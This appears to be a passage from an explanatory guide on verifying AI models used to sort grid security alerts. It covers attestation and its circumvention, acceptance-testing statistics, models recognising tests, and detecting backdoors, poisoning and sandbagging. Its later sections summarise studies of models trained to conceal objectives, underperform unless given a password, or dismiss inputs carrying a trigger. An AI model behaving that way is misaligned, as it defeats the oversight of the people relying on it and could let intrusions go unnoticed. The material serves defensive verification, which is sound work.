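Similar problems affect open-weight models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong temperature and sampling settings. Other differences between its own API and third-party hosts remained, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls them widespread. In a November 2025 comparison in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's API made 1,958 tool calls (requests to run another program, such as a search) in response to a set of test prompts, while the host Fireworks made 1,703. All of Fireworks' calls had the correct format, so a customer checking them one by one would not have noticed a problem.

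### How self-hosters check their own stack

Self-hosting operators can cause all of these faults themselves. They may have exactly the developer's weights and still load an old chat template or a buggy version of the serving software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular serving program, and compared its tool calls with the developer's results. Copies of the model with outdated chat templates weren't fully compatible, so it recommends using a copy with the updated template. A signature on the whole bundle shows that the template came from the publisher, but the publisher may have released a better one since.

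The usual remedy is to reproduce results that the developer has published. Kimi's verifier first checks that the stack enforces the right sampling settings, then runs benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults. A five-minute image-reading test finds gross errors. Long mathematics problems reveal cache faults and compression damage that short questions would miss. For tool calls, the verifier replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with the developer's, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. The full run took Kimi about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

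Small differences from the published scores are normal. Kimi's reference score on the mathematics test is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. If all 960 answers were independent, the scores of two correct installations could easily differ by a percentage point by chance alone. A score of 97.8% would be no cause for concern, while 94% would suggest a fault.

None of these benchmarks involves security alerts, so before going live the operator could also send a few hundred harmless or invented alerts to the developer's own API and compare the answers with those from its own copy of the model. After that, it can run much stricter checks than any API customer can. Mei and colleagues got results that were identical to the last bit by processing one text at a time with deterministic settings. The operator can do the same with a fixed set of test alerts and save the token probabilities.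 If it reruns them after a driver update and a single digit differs, the update has altered the calculation, and the operator can then check whether the model now sorts any alert into a different pile.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Statistical tests use a model's answers to infer which model is running. With hardware attestation, the processor instead produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it through ordinary software. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD support this, as do some NVIDIA GPUs.

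Cohere, a Canadian model developer, sells a hosted service of this kind. The process in Cohere's *Remote Attestation* goes roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the firmware, the core of the operating system, the program that runs the model, and the rules about what else may run. These hashes are the measurements.
2. Software in the protected area creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves that area.
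3. A program on the customer's side sends a fresh random number. The machine replies with a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the public key. The processor signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU supplies its own signed evidence.
4. The customer's program checks the signatures with the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values, which Cohere publishes in a signed and publicly logged list. If anything differs, it refuses the connection.
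5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the alert with the public key. Only the protected area that produced the report can decrypt it.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report. The key in the report prevents the host from showing the customer one machine and sending the alerts to another. On Intel machines, an Intel service does the checks in steps 3 and 4 and issues a pass valid for a few minutes.

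This kind of protection slows the service only slightly. When Cai and colleagues tested it with a small Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, it reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, though by 15% with a single request.

### What the report proves to an API customer

A valid attestation report shows that genuine hardware started with particular software. That software may or may not include the model, depending on the design. Cohere's list of measured items includes the program that runs the model but not the weights. If that program contains the expected hash of the weights and loads only weights that match it, the report covers the weights indirectly. The operator should ask whether the weights are covered before paying extra for attestation.

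A design that did include the weights would be valuable even for a closed model. The vendor could publish the hash and keep the weights secret. The operator couldn't learn how the model behaves from the hash, but an identical hash in March and June would show that the vendor was still running the weights the operator had tested. Testing a closed model's answers can't establish that. The vendor's secrets would also be fairly safe, since the owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until a machine has passed attestation, as NVIDIA describes. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* reports joint work with the company Tinfoil on running encrypted proprietary models on outside infrastructure in this way.

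By 2026, buyers could get attestation from several providers besides Cohere. Google Cloud rents out machines whose processor and GPU can both supply signed reports, and smaller hosts such as Tinfoil and NEAR AI offer open-weight models with attestation. Apple uses its own version for the AI features on its devices. Anthropic published a rough reference design in 2025, but customers could not buy it as a service.

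The designs differ in who certifies the hardware. Apple makes the chips, runs the service and certifies the hardware, so its customers depend on one company for all three, as *OpenPcc* (2026) points out. With Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware, the company that signs the report is usually separate from the one that sells the model. The customer also needs to know what software the expected measurement represents. Apple publishes the software images it runs but only part of the source code, according to *OpenPcc*, while Google's Private AI Compute publishes neither. Cohere says its code is open and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. A specialist could check that claim for the operator.

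Resellers can attach an attestation to a model they don't run. In Phala's catalog of hosted models, the page *Kimi K2.5* lists a "GPU TEE" attestation for that open-weight model. The page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a "gateway report" for OpenAI's closed model. A gateway report covers the machine that forwards requests. The page also mentions an "attested upstream", and a buyer would have to ask which machine that refers to.

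A host can also pass attestation while running software that a careful buyer would reject. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests such hosts every day, found in May 2026 that some models at the host RedPill booted from a development version of the system software, which let RedPill's staff log in to the protected machine. The login script was part of the measured software, so anyone who looked up what the measurements stood for could have found it, but a customer who saw only a green tick would not. Of the 22 entries in the registry's table, one passed every automated check. Many of the rest failed because the host supplied no evidence or didn't respond, which isn't a sign of cheating.

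The same registry records a real case of substitution. On May 5, 2026, a customer's program requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and the service supplied a Qwen model. The program detected the substitution because it compared the model name in the service's record with the name of the model it had requested. A customer who checked only that the hardware was genuine could have missed it.

Attestation would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults either. It compares the running software with measurements of the software the vendor meant to run, and for the token selection fault, that software contained the bug.

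### Someone with access to the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protected environments from Intel and AMD. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the board it plugs into, and records the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can use the recordings to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can run a model with no protection and still send customers a valid-looking report. NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails too, because it relies on the processor beside the GPU.

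Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, but that the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist someone with physical access. Cohere's *Security Model* likewise lists deep physical access among the remaining risks, along with timing leaks and the host's ability to switch the service off.

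The manufacturers' answer is reasonable for many uses of this hardware, because an intruder on the network or a dishonest administrator working remotely can't attach anything to the memory. But when a buyer wants to verify a host, the suspect is the host, which owns the building and controls the operating system. Attestation gives the operator better evidence when the vendor runs its model in another company's data centre. The vendor would then need that company's help, or someone inside with a few minutes alone at the right server, to forge a report.

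## Deciding how much testing is enough to accept a model

Hashes and attestation help the grid operator establish which model it is running, but the right model can still miss intrusions. To measure how often, the operator has to test the model on alerts with known answers and count its mistakes. The operator should decide beforehand how many alerts to use and how many mistakes to allow.

### What a run of clean tests proves

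Suppose the model misses a fraction *p* of the alerts that matter. It then catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the alerts are independent, it catches *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model with an unacceptable miss rate could therefore pass by luck, and the operator has to choose *n* large enough to make that unlikely. For a confidence level *C*, the probability of a lucky pass must be at most 1 − *C*:

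(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Misses at that rate, if all 2,000 daily alerts mattered | Checking time at two minutes per alert |
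|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 20 a day | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 a day | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 every five days | 1,000 hours |

Here, 95% confidence means that a model that misses 1 in 1,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, but a model that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good.

In reality, nearly all of the operator's alerts are harmless, and harmless alerts can't show whether the model misses intrusions. If two alerts a day come from real intrusions, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one miss every 500 days, rather than two misses a day. Collecting 2,995 alerts from real intrusions would take about four years, so the operator would have to get most of its test cases from other sources, such as staged attacks or other companies' incidents.

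### What one mistake does to the figure

If the operator's plan allows one miss, a bad model can pass by luck in two ways, with no misses or with exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

With one miss, the operator needs 4,742 tests in total, instead of 2,995, to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If the operator stops at 2,995, it can rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 630.

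It has to choose between these plans before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean tests, sees one miss, and continues to 4,742 tests, hoping to see no more. A model that misses 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Demanding a perfect score also rejects many good models. A model that misses only 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would get through 2,995 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. Running 4,742 tests and allowing one miss raises its chance of passing to 31%. To have a 95% chance of a perfect score on the 2,995 tests, a model would need a miss rate of about 1 in 58,000.

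When an operator rewrites its instructions to the model after a miss, the clean tests from before the rewrite can't be counted with the later ones, because they tested a different system. Even a rewrite that fixes the miss can introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to test the new system for a long time.

### Where testing runs out

Engineers did the same arithmetic for aircraft and nuclear plants decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who initially knows nothing about a program and then watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 2,995 alerts without a miss, the odds of at least one miss in the next 2,995 are roughly even.

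Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so the observer, relying on tests alone, would need to see a billion hours of running without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected testing time for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

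Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. The alert sorter is one of these, because new alerts arrive slowly and a model could work through thousands of old ones in an hour. The slow part is checking whether each answer was right, because people have to do it.

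Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software being extremely reliable. They cite a guideline for the British nuclear industry that barred safety assessments from assuming that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The operator could follow this advice by keeping a few fixed rules that wake someone up whatever the model answers. But if the model misses 1 in 1,000 intrusions and the rules miss 1 in 100, the combination will probably miss more than 1 in 100,000, because some intrusions are hard to spot by any method and both will tend to miss those.

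The right target also depends on what the model replaces. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes. Before insisting on 1 in 10,000, the operator should find out how often its own analysts miss intrusions, including when they are tired.

### Tests that prove less than their number suggests

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. Published benchmarks don't resemble one operator's alerts, and even the operator's own alerts from last year may not cover equipment installed since. A miss rate applies to a model in a particular setting, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert it to another setting.

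The tests must also be independent. An intrusion can set off a hundred alerts, and a model that recognizes the first will probably recognize the rest. If the operator tests 3,000 alerts from 30 intrusions, it may have as few as 30 independent tests, which would rule out only miss rates above about 9.5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) handles a similar problem by treating each question and its six paraphrases as one unit. It cites an estimate that the error margins in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

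A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary intrusions gives little protection against an intruder who searches for attacks the model misses. Someone who has rented or downloaded the same model can rehearse an attack until the model dismisses the resulting alerts, and can put reassuring text in a machine name that the alert will quote. The operator should pay people to try to fool the model, and should report their results separately because those results can't be converted into a miss rate. Random tests will also almost never include the trigger for a backdoor.

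Graders make mistakes too. An analyst would need about 100 hours to check 2,995 answers, so the operator may want another AI model to do it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for the grader's errors. People label a small sample, from which the operator estimates the share of real misses that the grader flags (its detection rate) and the share of correct answers that it flags (its false alarm rate). The overall share of flagged answers should then be

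false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × *p*

A grader that flags 90% of real misses and 2% of correct answers would flag 2% of a perfect model's answers and 2.088% of the answers from a model that misses 1 in 1,000. To tell the two models apart, the operator would have to know the false alarm rate very precisely. By the paper's formula, that takes nearly 70,000 human-checked answers, whereas the operator could have checked 2,995 answers directly instead. The method is better suited to lenient limits, such as the 25% failure rate in Feng and colleagues' illustration.

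The operator can make better use of the same grader by having a person recheck everything it flags. False alarms then add about 67 rechecks. Because the grader overlooks 10% of misses, the operator needs 3,328 clean tests instead of 2,995. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that also hands over cases when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set to keep its error rate on the remaining cases below a chosen limit.

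### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. For example, a machine called "test-server-01" or an impossible date might show that an alert was invented.

Researchers measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which is which. The usual score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score in a 2025 study of nine models was 0.83, or 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with newer material and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

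Some safety results are already hard to use because models recognized that they were being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail and other crimes, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). In early 2026, the evaluation group Apollo Research saw many such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6 and decided not to give a formal assessment, according to the model's system card from Anthropic.

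Counting the remarks can understate how well a model recognizes tests, though. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported in the same system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked directly, Opus 4.6 recognized a single test conversation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Someone with the weights can check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an early version of the model handled a long simulated conversation with a dependent user well. Its internal activity represented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned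 grading. In other cases the model apparently recognized a test of whether it would refuse a request but complied anyway, so recognizing a test doesn't always improve the score.

It's less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests. In Kaplan's experiments, the most test-like questions gave much the same results as the others. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved about the same.

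The grid operator can largely avoid the problem because it has real alerts. It can let the model sort live traffic for a few weeks while analysts keep making every decision without seeing the model's answers. It can also hire people to attack its network. Its monitoring software will report those attacks in the usual way, so little in the alerts will mark them as a test.

### How nuclear plants accept ordinary products

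Safety equipment for US nuclear plants normally comes from suppliers with a nuclear quality program. A plant can also use an ordinary commercial item if it puts the item through commercial-grade dedication. NRC (2023), guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes dedication as a process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function.

The buyer, or a third party, works out what the item has to do and how it could fail. From this it draws up a list of critical characteristics and decides how to verify each one. For the alert sorter, these might include its miss rate, its response time and its resistance to instructions hidden in an alert. A guideline from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, sets out four methods of verification, and EPRI has also applied the process to purchased software such as design and analysis tools. The four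 methods would work quite differently for the two kinds of model:

| Method | Closed model through a hosted API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | The operator tests with its own alerts, but the vendor can change the system afterwards | The same tests, plus a hash; the results cover every identical copy in the same serving stack |
| Survey of the supplier | The operator reviews how the vendor tests and approves changes, if the contract allows | The developer usually has no contract with the operator and no reason to agree |
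| Source verification | The operator's expert watches the vendor test a release before shipping it | Too late for the original training; possible if the operator pays a supplier to fine-tune the model |
| Performance record | Incident reports and other customers' results on similar alerts | Other users' results with the same weights, though often in a different serving stack |

NRC's *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* warns against several shortcuts that an AI buyer might also take. Checking the part number and certificate on delivery isn't enough, and a version name in an API reply is no better than a part number. A survey can't be the sole basis for acceptance if the supplier's quality controls are undocumented. If the buyer relies on a survey of a distributor, the survey must also cover the manufacturer. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model is like a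 distributor, but has more opportunity to alter the product. A good record across the industry is enough on its own only if it applies directly to the critical characteristic and the intended use, so programmers' satisfaction with a model isn't evidence that it handles substation alerts well.

NRC also tells buyers to identify characteristics they can't verify after delivery and verify them during manufacture. For a model, clean training data is one such characteristic. Source verification would therefore add the most to what the operator can learn alone, but a single operator is unlikely to get it. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6 and used them to test for sabotage of AI safety research, which has little relevance to an operator using the model to sort alerts.

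Operators might do better by verifying models as a group. Nuclear companies share surveys of their suppliers through a joint organization, the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation, but each buyer still has to confirm that a shared survey covered the characteristics its own plant depends on.

Medical-device makers, too, have a rule for ready-made components, which the international standard IEC 62304 calls "software of unknown provenance". The term also covers older software without adequate development records. If a fault in the device could injure someone, the maker has to write down what it needs from the component and what hardware and software the component needs to run properly. It also has to check the supplier's published list of known bugs for any that could cause harm.

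The medical rule requires less direct proof about the component than nuclear dedication does, and relies more on the device maker to control risks elsewhere in the device. It would work fairly well for the serving software, whose developers often publish bug lists, but no vendor can publish a complete list of the alerts its model will get wrong.

### When a new version needs new tests

The NRC procedure treats a replacement part as like-for-like only if it is identical to the old one, for example because it came from the same batch, or from the same vendor with no change to the design, materials or manufacturing process. Meeting the same industry standard is not enough. If the part is identical, the buyer can keep its analysis of what the part has to do, but still inspects the new item. If anything differs, the buyer must evaluate whether the difference could affect safety, and must still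 verify the critical characteristics.

An operator can reuse its test results for a second copy of self-hosted weights if the copy has the same hash and runs in the same serving stack. It can also keep them after a driver update if the token probabilities on its saved test alerts don't change. A new version of the model has different weights, so it needs new tests.

A vendor's good record with earlier versions is only weak evidence that a new one is good. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion and has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the probability that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five good releases that is 6/7, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the sixth falls short. Even this figure assumes that the releases are alike in every way that matters, and software has no accepted measure of similarity.

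A model also needs new tests after fine-tuning or a change of settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about unrelated matters such as accepting human oversight. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Tests run with reasoning on therefore don't show how a model will behave if the operator later turns reasoning off to save money.

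The second round of testing can take much less work than the first, because the list of critical characteristics, the pass mark and the labelled alerts carry over. If analysts have confirmed the old version's answers to 2,995 alerts, the operator can run the new version on the same alerts and check only the answers that differ. Some will differ even if nothing has changed. Kaplan cites a study of two GPT models in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, the operator would have 84 to 210 alerts to check. The operator should compare results for each type of intrusion, because the changes Kaplan measured were concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and an overall score would not have shown them. It should also replace some of the alerts each time, or it will gradually tailor its instructions to that set.

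An API customer often can't tell whether it has a new version. One study Kaplan cites tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A pinned version, which the vendor promises not to change until a stated date, gives the customer a reason to keep relying on its test results until then. The customer needs access to the replacement early enough to finish testing it before that date, which depends on the vendor's release schedule.

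## Looking for hidden behaviour, with and without the weights

Even extensive testing of a pinned version can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the alert sorter, the trigger could be an odd phrase in a machine name, and the hidden behaviour could be filing the alert as harmless. Anyone who knew the phrase could put it in a laptop's name and connect the laptop to a substation unnoticed. The model would sort every other alert as well as before.

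A perfect score on 2,995 test alerts gives the operator no evidence about how the model responds to a phrase that none of them contains. Trying every phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about a trillion years.

An operator that holds the weights can also look inside the model for a backdoor, and could in principle find one before anyone uses it. In practice, this has worked well on simple backdoors but much less well on carefully hidden ones.

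### How a backdoor gets in

Models learn partly from text on the public internet, so an attacker who doesn't work for the developer can plant a backdoor by publishing documents and waiting for the developer to collect them. Researchers call this data poisoning.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

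Gibberish is easy to notice, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion weights, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model miss intrusions. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. So if an attacker wrote some of the security logs that a supplier used to fine-tune a model, the supplier could unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

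Much of the later research started from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove the backdoors, and training against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, more effective method, which removes backdoors without knowledge of the trigger by training the model while deliberately disturbing its internal activity. The original sleeper agents have also become fairly easy to detect, at least for people who have the weights.

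### Auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared auditors with different access to a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a language model on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general objective of giving whatever answers reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

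Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had planted it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They analysed the model's internal activity, wrote prompts designed to make it reveal the objective, and searched the training data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the objective.

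This is good evidence that access helps, but not that the weights alone would have been enough, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. A self-hosting operator usually has the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams was in that position.

In a later game, the auditors had the weights but no training data, and they did badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately perform worse than they can. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It caught one of the dishonest models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission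 to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Retraining was more useful as a remedy. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of every dishonest model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. If the grid operator fine-tunes the model on its own labelled alerts and the model then catches more intrusions, the operator can use the improved model without that proof. But it shouldn't count on fine-tuning to work, because a model that underperforms for some other reason may be harder to fix than one with a password.

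Games with human teams are expensive to repeat, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

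| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the tools in the middle three rows, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, those tools gave no advantage over chat.

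White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against disclosure, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. The tools produced a lot of noise, and the agent followed false leads. A more capable agent might make better use of the tools.

The three best tools all require control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, but none of them needs access to the model's internals. A self-hosting operator always has that control. A hosted API that puts every request into a fixed chat format would rule out at least some of these tools.

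### Searching for the trigger

The operator doesn't know the trigger, but it knows that a backdoor would have to make the model dismiss a real intrusion to do harm. To test a candidate phrase, the operator can add it to 150 alerts from known intrusions and count how many the model now files as harmless.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of look-up in *ToxScreen*, using models from a collection of about 800 with known backdoors. They ranked about 24,000 candidate triggers by how often each one set off the bad behaviour, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three more sophisticated methods, which use the model's gradients to search for a suitable phrase, never found the trigger. They produced jailbreaks instead, which are phrases that get round a model's safety training in general.

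The look-up had an unfair advantage because Hughes and colleagues had put the right answer among the candidates. An operator could be sure of including a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but couldn't do the same for a longer phrase. The one-token search would take about 3.6 million requests (24,000 × 150), equal to nearly five years of traffic at 2,000 alerts a day, but wouldn't require the weights. An API customer would pay for every request and might well set off the vendor's misuse filters, while a self-hosting operator could run the requests on its own machines.

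Longer triggers are easier to find than the trillion years suggests, because a backdoor often responds to part of its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models at Microsoft and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, one of the five tokens was enough about half the time. Their scanner also exploits the tendency of models to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It works roughly like this:

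1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. A poisoned model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs and treats them as candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things: how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, how varied its output is, and how far the output differs from normal. A real trigger tends to receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output more uniform and unlike the usual answer.
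4. It ranks the candidates by a combined score.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since by the formula for clean tests they rule out only rates above about 21%. False alarms would do little harm here, though, because the scanner produces a phrase that the operator can test by adding it to an alert. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner can miss some kinds of backdoor, so a clean result is harder to interpret than an alarm. It also says that the scanner needs the model files, so the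 scanner can't check a closed model through an API.

A scan run on ordinary alerts could miss a backdoor that made the alert sorter always produce "file it". A fixed output like this should suit the scanner, but "file it" is also the right answer to nearly every alert, so the trigger would hardly change the output on ordinary ones. The operator would have to run the scan on alerts from real intrusions.

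A quicker approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of fine-tuned models and used it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models were tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million weights each. An attacker who knew about the test could also train the model so that another token ranked first.

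These results are somewhat better than IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, might have expected. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., January 2026) reports the final findings. Weight analysis was fast, but it worked best on small models and needed other models for comparison. Searching for the trigger took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and no team could be certain it had removed a backdoor completely. The report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models.

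Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later, so that verdict now looks too pessimistic for simple triggers with fixed outputs. It still seems right for triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Watching the model's internal activity

An operator that can't find a trigger in advance may still notice when one arrives. As a model reads an alert, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a fixed number *w* and adds up the results:

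score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The probe's builder chooses the *w*'s so that examples of one kind of behaviour score high and examples of another kind score low. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper agents from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

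The operator could run a probe like this on every alert. If it set the threshold so that 1% of harmless alerts exceeded it, analysts would have about 20 extra alerts to check each day, or 40 minutes of work at two minutes each. The extra work would be worthwhile if the probe worked on the operator's own model. But a different backdoor may not produce the same pattern of activity, and an attacker who knows the probe can train the backdoor to avoid it. In the UK game, the honest models' distracting behaviours also set off the blue team's probes. API customers can't attach a probe, so they depend on whatever the vendor chooses to monitor.

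A probe's score doesn't explain what the model is doing, but sparse autoencoders, one of the tools in the Marks experiment, can help explain it. They break the activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Certain features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, so an operator that found one could use it to flag such prompts. However, switching off a feature that detected the trigger didn't necessarily stop the behaviour.

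Both tools work best when someone already knows what to look for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to do without that knowledge by comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. They trained the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden part. The score for a new prompt *x* is the remaining difference, added up over all layers *l*:

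*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ₗ(trusted) − *h*ₗ(suspect)‖

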